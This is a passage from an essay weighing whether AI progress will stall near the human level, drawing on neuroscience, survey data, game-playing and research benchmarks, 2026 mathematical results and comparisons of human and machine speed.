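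Thinner nerve fibres would save space, but the thinnest ones in the brain may already be about as thin as they can be. The neuroscientists Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2005 that a fibre much thinner than a tenth of a micrometre would be unreliable. A fibre fires when protein gates in its membrane open, and occasionally a gate opens by chance. One stray gate can set off a false impulse in a very thin fibre, though it makes no difference in a thick one. The thinnest fibres found in real brains are close to the calculated limit. Some neuroscientists conclude from results like this that evolution has little room left to improve the brain, because larger brains would be slower and use more energy, and smaller neurons would be less reliable.

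This limit may well hold for brains, but it comes from protein gates in a membrane, which chips don't have. A chip's narrowest wires are already several times thinner than the thinnest nerve fibre. Chips have limits of their own, such as how quickly engineers can remove heat, but there is no reason for those limits to produce the same level of intelligence as the limits on neurons.

Evolution also had no tendency to produce the best brain that neurons allow. Natural selection favours extra intelligence only if the gain in surviving descendants outweighs the losses from needing more food, greater danger at birth and more years of dependence. Fossil skulls suggest that brains had reached about their present size 300,000 years ago, long before anyone did algebra, so selection for skill at mathematics can't have set that size. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that people are probably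 the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because on an evolutionary timescale they started one almost as soon as they could.

All this explains why people would be at their present level even if much higher levels were possible, but it doesn't show that they are possible. Someone who believes in a ceiling can reply that more power, more space and better wiring would add very little intelligence. A participant in the LessWrong thread *Discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum* comes close to this view, arguing that the brain is large even by the standards of current AI, and that pushing machines much beyond people is therefore often expensive. That would make progress past the human level slow and costly, but it wouldn't stop it.

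### Would a limit at the human level be a coincidence?

Chalmers thought it unlikely that human thinking is close to the limits of what is physically possible. He granted that physics and the theory of computation might limit intelligence, but said it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come near such a limit. A cheetah's top speed of about 100 kilometres an hour depends on its muscles, its bones and the antelopes it evolved to catch, so the engineers who built the first cars had no reason to expect the same limit to apply to cars.

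Chalmers also doubted that people were at a local maximum, where every small change makes a mind worse, because a mind can vary in so many ways. On a hillside, a spot where every direction leads down is harder to find with a thousand directions than with two. Natural selection weakens this argument because it moves species uphill, so a species that has been evolving for a long time is more likely to be near a peak than one placed at random. His stronger argument is that evolution has to move by small steps, whereas a designer who sees a promising but very different design can go straight to it.

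The coincidence argument fails if something connects the limit to people. Chalmers gave the example of brain emulation. A perfect copy of a person's brain would be exactly as intelligent as that person, so improving a copy's accuracy would not take it beyond human level. Chalmers called a method of building AI "extendible" if developers could easily improve it, and argued that an extendible method that produced human-level AI would soon produce something better. Brain emulation isn't extendible, at least by itself, but machine learning seems to be, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

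Deutsch's universality is another possible link between the human level and a ceiling for machines. If minds that cross a certain threshold can understand everything, evolution would have reached the top in the same step that produced people. Human training data is a third possible link, because machines that learn from people's work and judgements could stall near the best that people can produce or recognise. Of these, only universality would make the limit permanent.

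A prediction that machines will stop near the human level therefore needs one of these mechanisms, or another like them.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Whether a limit near human level would be a coincidence depends partly on how wide the human range is. Yudkowsky argues that it is very narrow: on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein would be almost at the same point, though people tend to picture them near opposite ends. If he is right, a limit inside the human range or just above it would be a remarkable coincidence.

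Scott Alexander described what this would mean for forecasts in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and that of Einstein on 2 January.

Brain anatomy gives Yudkowsky some support. According to tickybob, in *How wide is human level intelligence*, another LessWrong discussion, the number of neurons in the human cortex has a standard deviation of 10% to 17%. Someone three standard deviations above the average therefore has about two to three times as many neurons as someone three below. AI developers often increase the computing power behind a new model by more than that.

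Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, rejected the whole line of reasoning. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she asked readers to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones are slow because something in them is broken, such as a fuel tank. A mechanic could repair one in an afternoon because it already has most of the design of a fast car. An amateur building her own car might look at the yard and conclude that once her car can crawl, it will soon be racing. But her car lacks that design, and getting it from a crawl to racing speed could take two centuries.

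Grace thinks people may differ in intelligence for a similar reason. Each generation has new mutations, most of those that matter are harmful, and selection removes them only gradually. People would therefore vary in intelligence whether a better mind was easy or hard to design. She added that a dead brain can closely resemble a living one, yet nobody thinks a machine at the level of a dead person is about to overtake the living. A commenter objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains can be similar in structure and still differ in an important way.

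AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that the range is wide. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These comparisons cover only people who had chosen the field, so the full human range should be wider. But training, interest and effort also affect the results, and a tenfold difference in output does not necessarily mean a tenfold difference in ability.

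The mutation theory counts against the idea that people are near a maximum. If everyone carries some harmful mutations, a person with none would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, with the same kind of brain. Alexander cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering to remove such mutations could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. That figure extrapolates extremely far beyond any known person, and the effects of so many genes might not add up. But even a small fraction of the gain would mean that neurons can support much more intelligence than present-day geniuses have.

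Alexander found Grace's data convincing but her explanation incomplete, because the theory doesn't explain why the gap between an average person and Einstein should look large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person. He considered several other explanations.

Perhaps people use very little of their brains' power on tasks like chess. He compares this to a child whose gaming computer is locked to run only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of sums a second on a machine that could do billions. People who are good at chess might have found a way to use more of their brains' power. But driving depends on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do, and he thought self-driving cars had also been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

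Machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average that happens to fall in the human range. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes AI as combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. Alexander accepted that this happens but found it odd that the average falls in the human range so often.

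His last suggestion was that the human range is enormous, because people are so far beyond other animals. He imagined a zoological IQ on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gained four points a year, starting from zero, it would reach the chimpanzee after five years, the village idiot after twelve and a half, and Einstein after fifty. It would spend three-quarters of that time between the village idiot and Einstein. Someone living through those decades could easily mistake slow progress through the human range for a ceiling.

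But a wide range also counts against a ceiling. If evolution took minds from 20 to 200 in a few million years, mostly by enlarging an existing design, intelligence must be fairly easy to increase once the basic design works. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

### How long machines took to cross it

AI Impacts measured how long machines took to go from beginner level to outperforming the best people. The times in the table come from its work up to 2020.

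| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best player, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Above the best player | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional level | About 21 years |
| Sorting photographs into categories | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

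The chess figures show no sign that progress slowed once machines passed the best people. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program was rated about 800 in 1957, 2,902 in 2006 and 3,558 in July 2020. Programs gained about 43 points a year on the way up to the human record and about 47 a year afterwards. The early ratings are rough, and ratings for programs aren't strictly comparable with ratings for people.

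Progress in Go also continued past the human level. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) notes that AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and that by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) found no sign that progress in StarCraft was ending.

AI crossed the human range more quickly in classifying photographs, but the human standard was much lower than in the slow cases. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people got between 74% and 89% right, allowing five guesses for each picture. The expert, a researcher who had practised on a few hundred images, got 94.9%. Nobody spends twenty years learning to sort photographs into a thousand categories, as grandmasters do with chess. If someone did, the human range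 might be wider and the crossing slower.

More recent crossings have been much faster. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that between 2023 and 2026 AI systems passed experts' scores on a growing set of well-defined tasks, including graduate-level science questions and structured medical diagnosis. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tried to date these crossings by adding groups of people, treated as if they were models, to a scale that ranks AI models by their results on many tests.

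| Group | Score | When the best AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

On this scale, the distance from an expert to a top performer equals the distance from an average person to an expert. That fits Grace's view that the range is wide, at least near the top. Yet AI went from average to expert level in under two and a half years, so crossing a wide range need not take decades with enough money and computing power.

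The dates are uncertain, partly because most groups of people have only two to four results. The analysis also leaves out eight tests, most of them common-sense tests that are easy for people and hard for machines. When those tests were included, the average person scored above the experts, which shows that a single scale fits people and machines poorly. Several newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, so the projected date for top performers may be too late.

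A follow-up, *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* (2026), separates different kinds of ability. It estimates that in the summer of 2026 AI was only just reaching the skilled generalist's level at *agentic* tasks, which take many actions to complete, and that human experts still led in fluid intelligence. The fluid intelligence estimate predates GPT-6 Astra's September results on ARC-AGI-3. The estimated dates moved by months or years in four of the ten runs of the statistical model.

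### What researchers expect after the human level

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers how long machines would stay near the human level, in a survey called *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They told respondents to assume that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers from 170 respondents were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

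AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2022 survey of 738 researchers. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of reaching the human level. Most researchers therefore seem to reject a permanent ceiling near the human level. But the median answer also leaves a 40% chance that machines would still not be vastly better after thirty years, which is a serious possibility of a long plateau.

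The AI Impacts surveys define human-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Machines that only just met this definition would probably already be far beyond people at many tasks.

Researchers now expect that starting point sooner. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial news article from Portfolio, reports the results of the newest AI Impacts survey, which came out in September 2026 but dates from December 2024. The organisers analysed 1,580 responses after inviting 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median year by which respondents gave human-level machines a 50% chance of existing was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably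 underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

Small changes in wording can greatly change such answers. In the newest survey, the median year was 2042 for the automation of every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes an even larger gap, of 69 years, in the 2023 survey. If the same researchers can put two such similar events half a century apart, their estimates of what happens afterwards deserve little weight.

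Newer surveys show no consensus. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided over whether AI systems that design their successors would set off runaway progress. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% thought that machines as capable as a well-trained person already existed, and about 6% thought that machines far beyond the best experts did. The sample is small, but some of these researchers evidently believe that machines have matched a well-trained person without far surpassing the best experts.

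The survey questions also don't separate speed from capability. A researcher might think that no machine will ever have an idea beyond the reach of a good scientist, but that machines will have ten thousand good ideas an hour. She could reasonably answer that such machines would be vastly better than people at every profession. Someone who expects machine minds to be as far above people as people are above mice would give the same answer.

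## Telling speed from capability in games, mathematics and research

Surveys mix speed with capability, but an experiment can sometimes separate them by giving people more time, or machines less, and checking whether the performance gap closes. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI to a debater's pace, and its lead disappeared.

Let H(t) be the quality of the work a person can do in time t, and M(t) the same for a machine. If the machine is *s* times faster and otherwise no different, then

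M(t) = H(s × t)

for every t, so a person with *s* times as long always catches up. If the machine is more capable, it can reach some level of quality that the person never will. Suppose a person and two machines work through the same book of puzzles.

| Time allowed | Person | Machine that is only 60 times faster | Machine that is more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10% solved | 50% | 50% |
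| 1 hour | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 60 hours | 70% | 70% | 99% |

With a one-minute limit, the two machines look equally good and far better than the person. The difference between the machines appears only when all three have more time.

The test is more conclusive when extra time closes the gap between the person and the machine, because that shows the gap was in speed. If the gap stays open, the person may just need more time. Her score has to stop rising before anyone can conclude that the machine is more capable.

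People are also difficult to study in these experiments. They get tired and bored, so their sixtieth hour of work is usually less productive than their first. A machine that is 10,000 times faster than a person does five working years of human work in an hour, but few experts will take part in a study for even two days. A mathematician without a computer isn't doing her normal job, but if she has an AI assistant, the experiment no longer measures what she can do on her own.

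Giving the machine less time avoids some of these problems but creates another. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran an AI agent on machine-learning tasks with several time limits. The prompts were almost identical except for the limit and the reminders of time left, yet the agent's results at the same point in a run varied a good deal with the total time allowed. It seems to have explored more when it had longer. Stopping a ten-hour run after one hour therefore doesn't show what the agent would have done with a one-hour limit, and the same is surely true of people.

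### Chess and Go

Chess programs don't tire, and anyone can set how long they search. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, matched versions that searched to different depths against each other. Each extra half-move of depth added roughly 200 rating points. For later programs, a common rule of thumb was that each doubling of computing power added 50 to 70 points, with smaller gains at the highest levels, where most games end in draws.

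This rule gives a rough idea of how much time a person would need to catch up, if extra time helped people as much as it helps programs. The best program of 2020 had a rating 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. At 60 points per doubling, Carlsen would need

676 ÷ 60 ≈ 11.3 doublings, or about 2,500 times as long

A player in a slow tournament has around three minutes a move, so that comes to about five days of unbroken thought for each move.

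Correspondence players, who used to send their moves by post, have days per move, but they have also used chess programs for decades. In 2005 the chess machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5½ games to ½. Around the same time it lost both games of a correspondence match to Arno Nickel, who had months to think and other programs to help him. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the extra time. The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters make fewer serious mistakes in slow games than in rapid ones, but nobody has shown that their play keeps improving at that rate as the time per move goes from minutes to days.

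Looking at slower machines gives a clearer answer. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a phone, won a tournament with results good enough for a world champion while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. It could do this with less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's search speed because it was much better at choosing which positions to examine and at judging them.

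Researchers at Google DeepMind went further in 2024 and removed the search. They trained a neural network on ten million games to predict how the chess program Stockfish would judge each move. The network played by assessing every legal move once and choosing the best. It reached a rating of 2,895, about grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, where ratings run higher than official ones. Its opponents had a few minutes for the whole game, so a top grandmaster with two hours might well have beaten it. Search matters even more in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's network was about 2,100 rating points weaker without it, though still around professional level.

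Much of the machines' lead in chess comes from speed, but they play like very strong humans even without it. Speed in training produced that skill. The network learned its judgement from positions that Stockfish had searched. AlphaZero learned without such data, by playing 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so she would need about 240 lifetimes to match it.

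The time test has two versions, one that gives people longer to answer and one that gives them longer to learn. Defenders of the human-level ceiling could argue that a person with 240 lifetimes of practice would play as well as AlphaZero, and perhaps she would, if she could remember it all. But extra time during a game would not give her that experience, so for anyone who has to play the machine, the difference is one of capability.

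How close the best humans come to perfect play varies between games. In English draughts, the best human was probably very close. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in over forty years, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

The best chess programs now draw almost every game they play against each other from the normal starting position. If a perfect player beat the best program once in ten games and drew the rest, it would score 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 rating points. Carlsen, by comparison, is 676 points below the best program. Ratings may understate how much programs can still improve, though, because a mistake that no opponent punishes doesn't change the result.

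Go has more room for play above the human level. In 2018 the program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, after giving him a two-stone handicap, which amounts to a free extra move at the start. But the best Go programs also have large gaps in their play. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against one of them by slowly surrounding its stones, which it failed to detect. Another program had found this tactic by playing against a copy of its target. More search time made such defeats less common but didn't prevent them.

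### Research against the clock

METR's RE-Bench (2024), the best-known time-matched comparison in research, gave 61 human experts and several AI agents the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could try out solutions more than ten times as quickly as people but made poorer use of additional time, so the two-hour results alone would have been misleading.

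Newer models may still need longer than testers usually allow. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write material for training other models. On the same 24 tasks, the model kimi-k3 scored 0.184 with a limit of 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. Its score on the type of task where it had been weakest rose from 0.06 to 0.44. The shorter limit therefore accounted for much of what had looked like a lack of ability. *TML-Bench* (2026), which gives agents between 4 and 20 minutes to analyse tables of data, treats producing a quick first answer and gradually improving it as two different capabilities.

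On open scientific problems, more time seems to help less. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 135 submissions by nine agents working on questions from 15 papers. The slowest agent, a DeepSeek model, took a median of 19.5 hours and met only about 53% of the criteria specific to its line of research. Across the agents, longer runs went with worse results. This is partly because the slow agents were also weak, but the researchers also found no benefit from longer runs when they compared the same agent's runs on different papers. Unlike AutoDataBench, the study didn't assign running times, so an agent may have run longer because the problem was harder.

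*When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

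These figures can't show a large gap in capability, because they stop after the person's first day. Making code four times faster means doubling its speed twice, and 52 times faster means doubling it 5.7 times. If the researcher kept doubling the code's speed at the same rate, she would match the machine in 11 to 23 hours. She would probably slow down well before that, since the easiest savings come first, but she might get there in a month. Volunteers who competed to speed up the training of another small language model cut the time from 45 minutes to about three within roughly a year. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a later experiment in which AI agents reportedly beat a human baseline on that task too.

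### Six days and two rejections

All these tasks have a score that a computer can calculate. Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when agents have to decide for themselves what counts as an answer. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had five days, later extended to six, to write its own paper on each question, with $3,000 to spend on model use and separate funds for computing. The original authors then reviewed the results.

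They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had begun with ideas much like the authors' own. But they dropped the most promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

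The agents did not seem to fail for lack of time. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. During the extra day, one made a last attempt at a new method, which failed, and the other submitted its final draft with two hours remaining. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions in different software, failed in similar ways.

This is good evidence of a shortfall in judgement, though two papers are a small sample and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had also argued publicly that AI would change the world slowly. Still, they published the reviews, and the twelve collaborators they surveyed beforehand gave the papers a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. *1GC-7RC* (2026), which tested coding agents on seven machine-learning tasks, likewise found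 reliable engineering and a "clear creativity gap". In five of the tasks, the winner led because of one unobvious trick that no other agent found.

### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, by contrast, machines solved problems in 2026 that people had failed to solve for decades. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

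On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that it claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Almost all of the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

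About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Such a check is very reliable, but it covers only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution.

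The October manuscripts had more ordinary faults. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

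OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve certain problems grows exponentially with their size. If the disproof holds up, a limit that computer scientists expected to apply to every machine is weaker than they thought. OpenAI also released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in a small space, but withheld a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills theory of physics while five physicists examined it.

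Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. One of OpenAI's October results had shown that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which means the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers this bound to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the bound falls from about a hundred trillion to about a hundred million.

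Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter version. Rubinstein's 265-page account of the ideas, written with help from several AI systems, is still incomplete.

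### What more time would have done

Most of the October results could have come from a machine that is faster than a good mathematician but no cleverer. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, or about 750,000 to 15 million words. A person writing out a thousand words of reasoning an hour would need five months to seven and a half years of full-time work to produce that much, and mathematicians often take that long to solve an open problem.

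The Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way, because people had already had 167 years, since 1859, to prove it and had not done so. But they might have proved it before long. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of some 900 pages without AI, though it has gaps and nobody knows whether he can fill them. If he can, people were about to solve the problem without AI. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that people and AI together might solve it by 2050.

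Claude also had help from Levent Alpöge. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces the letter in which Alpöge describes his part. He says he started with two ideas from a simplified problem, one of them new, and guided the work to the right analogous setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but he also gives up some of the credit for the best-known proof of the century.

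### New ideas or old ones?

Mathematicians who have studied the earlier proofs mostly found known ideas in new combinations. The October result on the zeta function needed no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although experts had long expected it to need them. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The disproof of Erdős's conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. People substantially improved on the disproof within weeks.

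The computer scientist Henry Yuen had a similar reaction when an OpenAI model solved a problem that he had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the proof starts where his own paper stopped, then gets past the limits of his method with tricks that specialists in two other fields probably know between them. The model drew more directly on other people's work in at least two cases from August. Experts told Scientific American that those proofs used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

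Speed alone might seem enough for combining known ideas. If mathematics has 10,000 useful techniques, they form about 50 million pairs, and a fast machine can try more of those pairs than a person can. Anthropic's Claude worked a little like this in August, when it raised the proven minimum share of zeta zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed, and then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

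But a mathematician who knows 300 of the 10,000 techniques has only about 45,000 pairs to try. With more time, she could try more of those pairs, but she couldn't try any others unless she used the time to learn other fields. The machine's advantage is then partly knowledge, and Hutter allowed that minds of equal intelligence could differ in what they know. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford suspects that knowledge isn't the only difference. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says that people had toyed with many of the ideas in the October proof but may have lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine them. Unlike a lack of courage, a lack of mental capacity would be a limit on human intelligence.

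People can also be sure of something false. An influential 1996 paper asserted that a certain mathematical object couldn't exist, but an AI later found one. The mathematician Engel told Quanta Magazine that without the AI, "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer." The obstacle was probably the mistaken belief rather than a lack of speed or intelligence, since a person who had ignored the paper might have found the object too.

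The Riemann proof may be different. Keating's first impression was that it uses quite different ideas from the October proof, and Alpöge describes some of them as new. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it is too early to tell because the proof is so long and untidy. But in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician and broadcaster Kit Yates (2026) thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of human thought. Even if he is right, that would not settle the argument with Deutsch, whose theory allows a machine to find the proof first as long as people can eventually understand it. Rubinstein's account suggests that they are beginning to understand it.

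### Tests that people wrote

Mathematicians' opinions matter here because the usual benchmarks can't measure how far a machine is above people. Benchmark writers need to know the right answers, so they normally include only questions that somebody has solved. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, is a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote, with answers a computer can check. The First Proof challenge used problems from its authors' own research. At least a couple had been open for years, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the authors had solved them by the time they set the challenge.

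A machine slightly better than the people who wrote such a test would score close to 100%, and so would one a thousand times better. When scores level off at the top, researchers call the benchmark *saturated*. Saturation happens quickly. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark for reproducing published research results, AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. On a chart, a saturated benchmark looks just like a human-level ceiling, because in both cases scores rise rapidly to the level of the best people and then stop. The capped ARC-AGI-3 scores have the same problem.

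Some measures have no fixed top score. A chess program can keep gaining rating points as long as it has opponents to beat, and code can run 52 or 500 times faster, up to the limits of the hardware. These measures can show that a machine is still improving after it passes people, but they don't separate speed from capability without a time test.

Open problems also avoid the cap, but they make machines look more capable than they are. Nobody has solved these problems yet, so the human score is zero by definition and any success looks superhuman. But mathematicians solve open problems every week, and nobody concludes that they have surpassed human intelligence. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same open problems and the same amount of time, then count each side's successes and failures.

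OpenAI hasn't published enough for anyone to do this. Sutherland wants it to release the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Leech and colleagues point out that the model produced results on about 9% of the problems in October, whereas OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Without both lists of problems, nobody outside the company can tell how much of that difference comes from the choice of problems.

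## How large the gap in speed is, and what speed alone can do

Estimates of *s*, the number of times faster a machine works than a person, run from about ten to many millions, mostly because people measure different things.

### From chips to thoughts

The largest estimates of the speed gap come from comparing hardware. If a neuron fires 100 times a second and a chip's clock ticks three billion times, the chip is 30 million times faster. Light in an optical fibre travels about two million times faster than an impulse in the fastest nerves.

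If Anyone Builds It estimates, more cautiously, that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural impulse. This is an argument about what physics allows, and it assumes circuits built for exactly this job. It doesn't describe how present-day AI works.

A language model uses up nearly all of its hardware advantage on each word. At 100 tokens a second, which is about 75 words, the clock ticks 40 million times for every word. Someone who speaks three words a second has time for only about 33 firings of any one neuron per word. The machine therefore uses about 1.2 million times as many ticks per word as the brain uses firings, and its advantage shrinks to

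30 million ÷ 1.2 million = 25

The brain needs so few steps because billions of neurons work at once. A chip also does many calculations at once, but it needs about 100 billion of them for each token and spends much of its time waiting for the model's parameters to arrive from memory.

### Words per minute

Comparing output is simpler. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a model that produces 100 tokens a second writes

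100 × 0.75 × 60 = 4,500 words a minute

*No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023) timed 94 Dutch-speaking adults as they read short texts and talked about their daily lives. The science journalist Zimmer (2024) cites a Finnish typing study of 168,000 volunteers.

| Human activity | Words a minute | How many times faster the model writes |
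|---|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 | 88 |
| Typing, very fast | 120 | 38 |
| Reading aloud | 160 | 28 |
| Talking | 176–180 | 25 |
| Reading silently | 252 | 18 |

People type more slowly when they also have to decide what to say. The debaters in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments wrote about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking.

The gap is larger for reading than for writing, because a model has to produce its tokens one at a time but can process the tokens of a document together. A model that reads 7,500 words in two seconds is about 900 times faster than a person, who needs half an hour.

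### Ten bits a second

Words are a poor unit for comparing activities as different as typing and solving a puzzle. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used bits instead. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so a typist who copies two five-letter words a second handles

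2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second

In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. One of 1,000 possibilities takes about ten bits to specify.

Slow fingers don't seem to be why people process information so slowly. In one competition, a contestant studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at about 12 bits a second, without needing to move quickly. Zheng and Meister found rates from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The eye's light-sensitive cells can send more than a billion bits a second.

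The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and help them recover when they trip. He told Zimmer that including those signals would make the rate far higher, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

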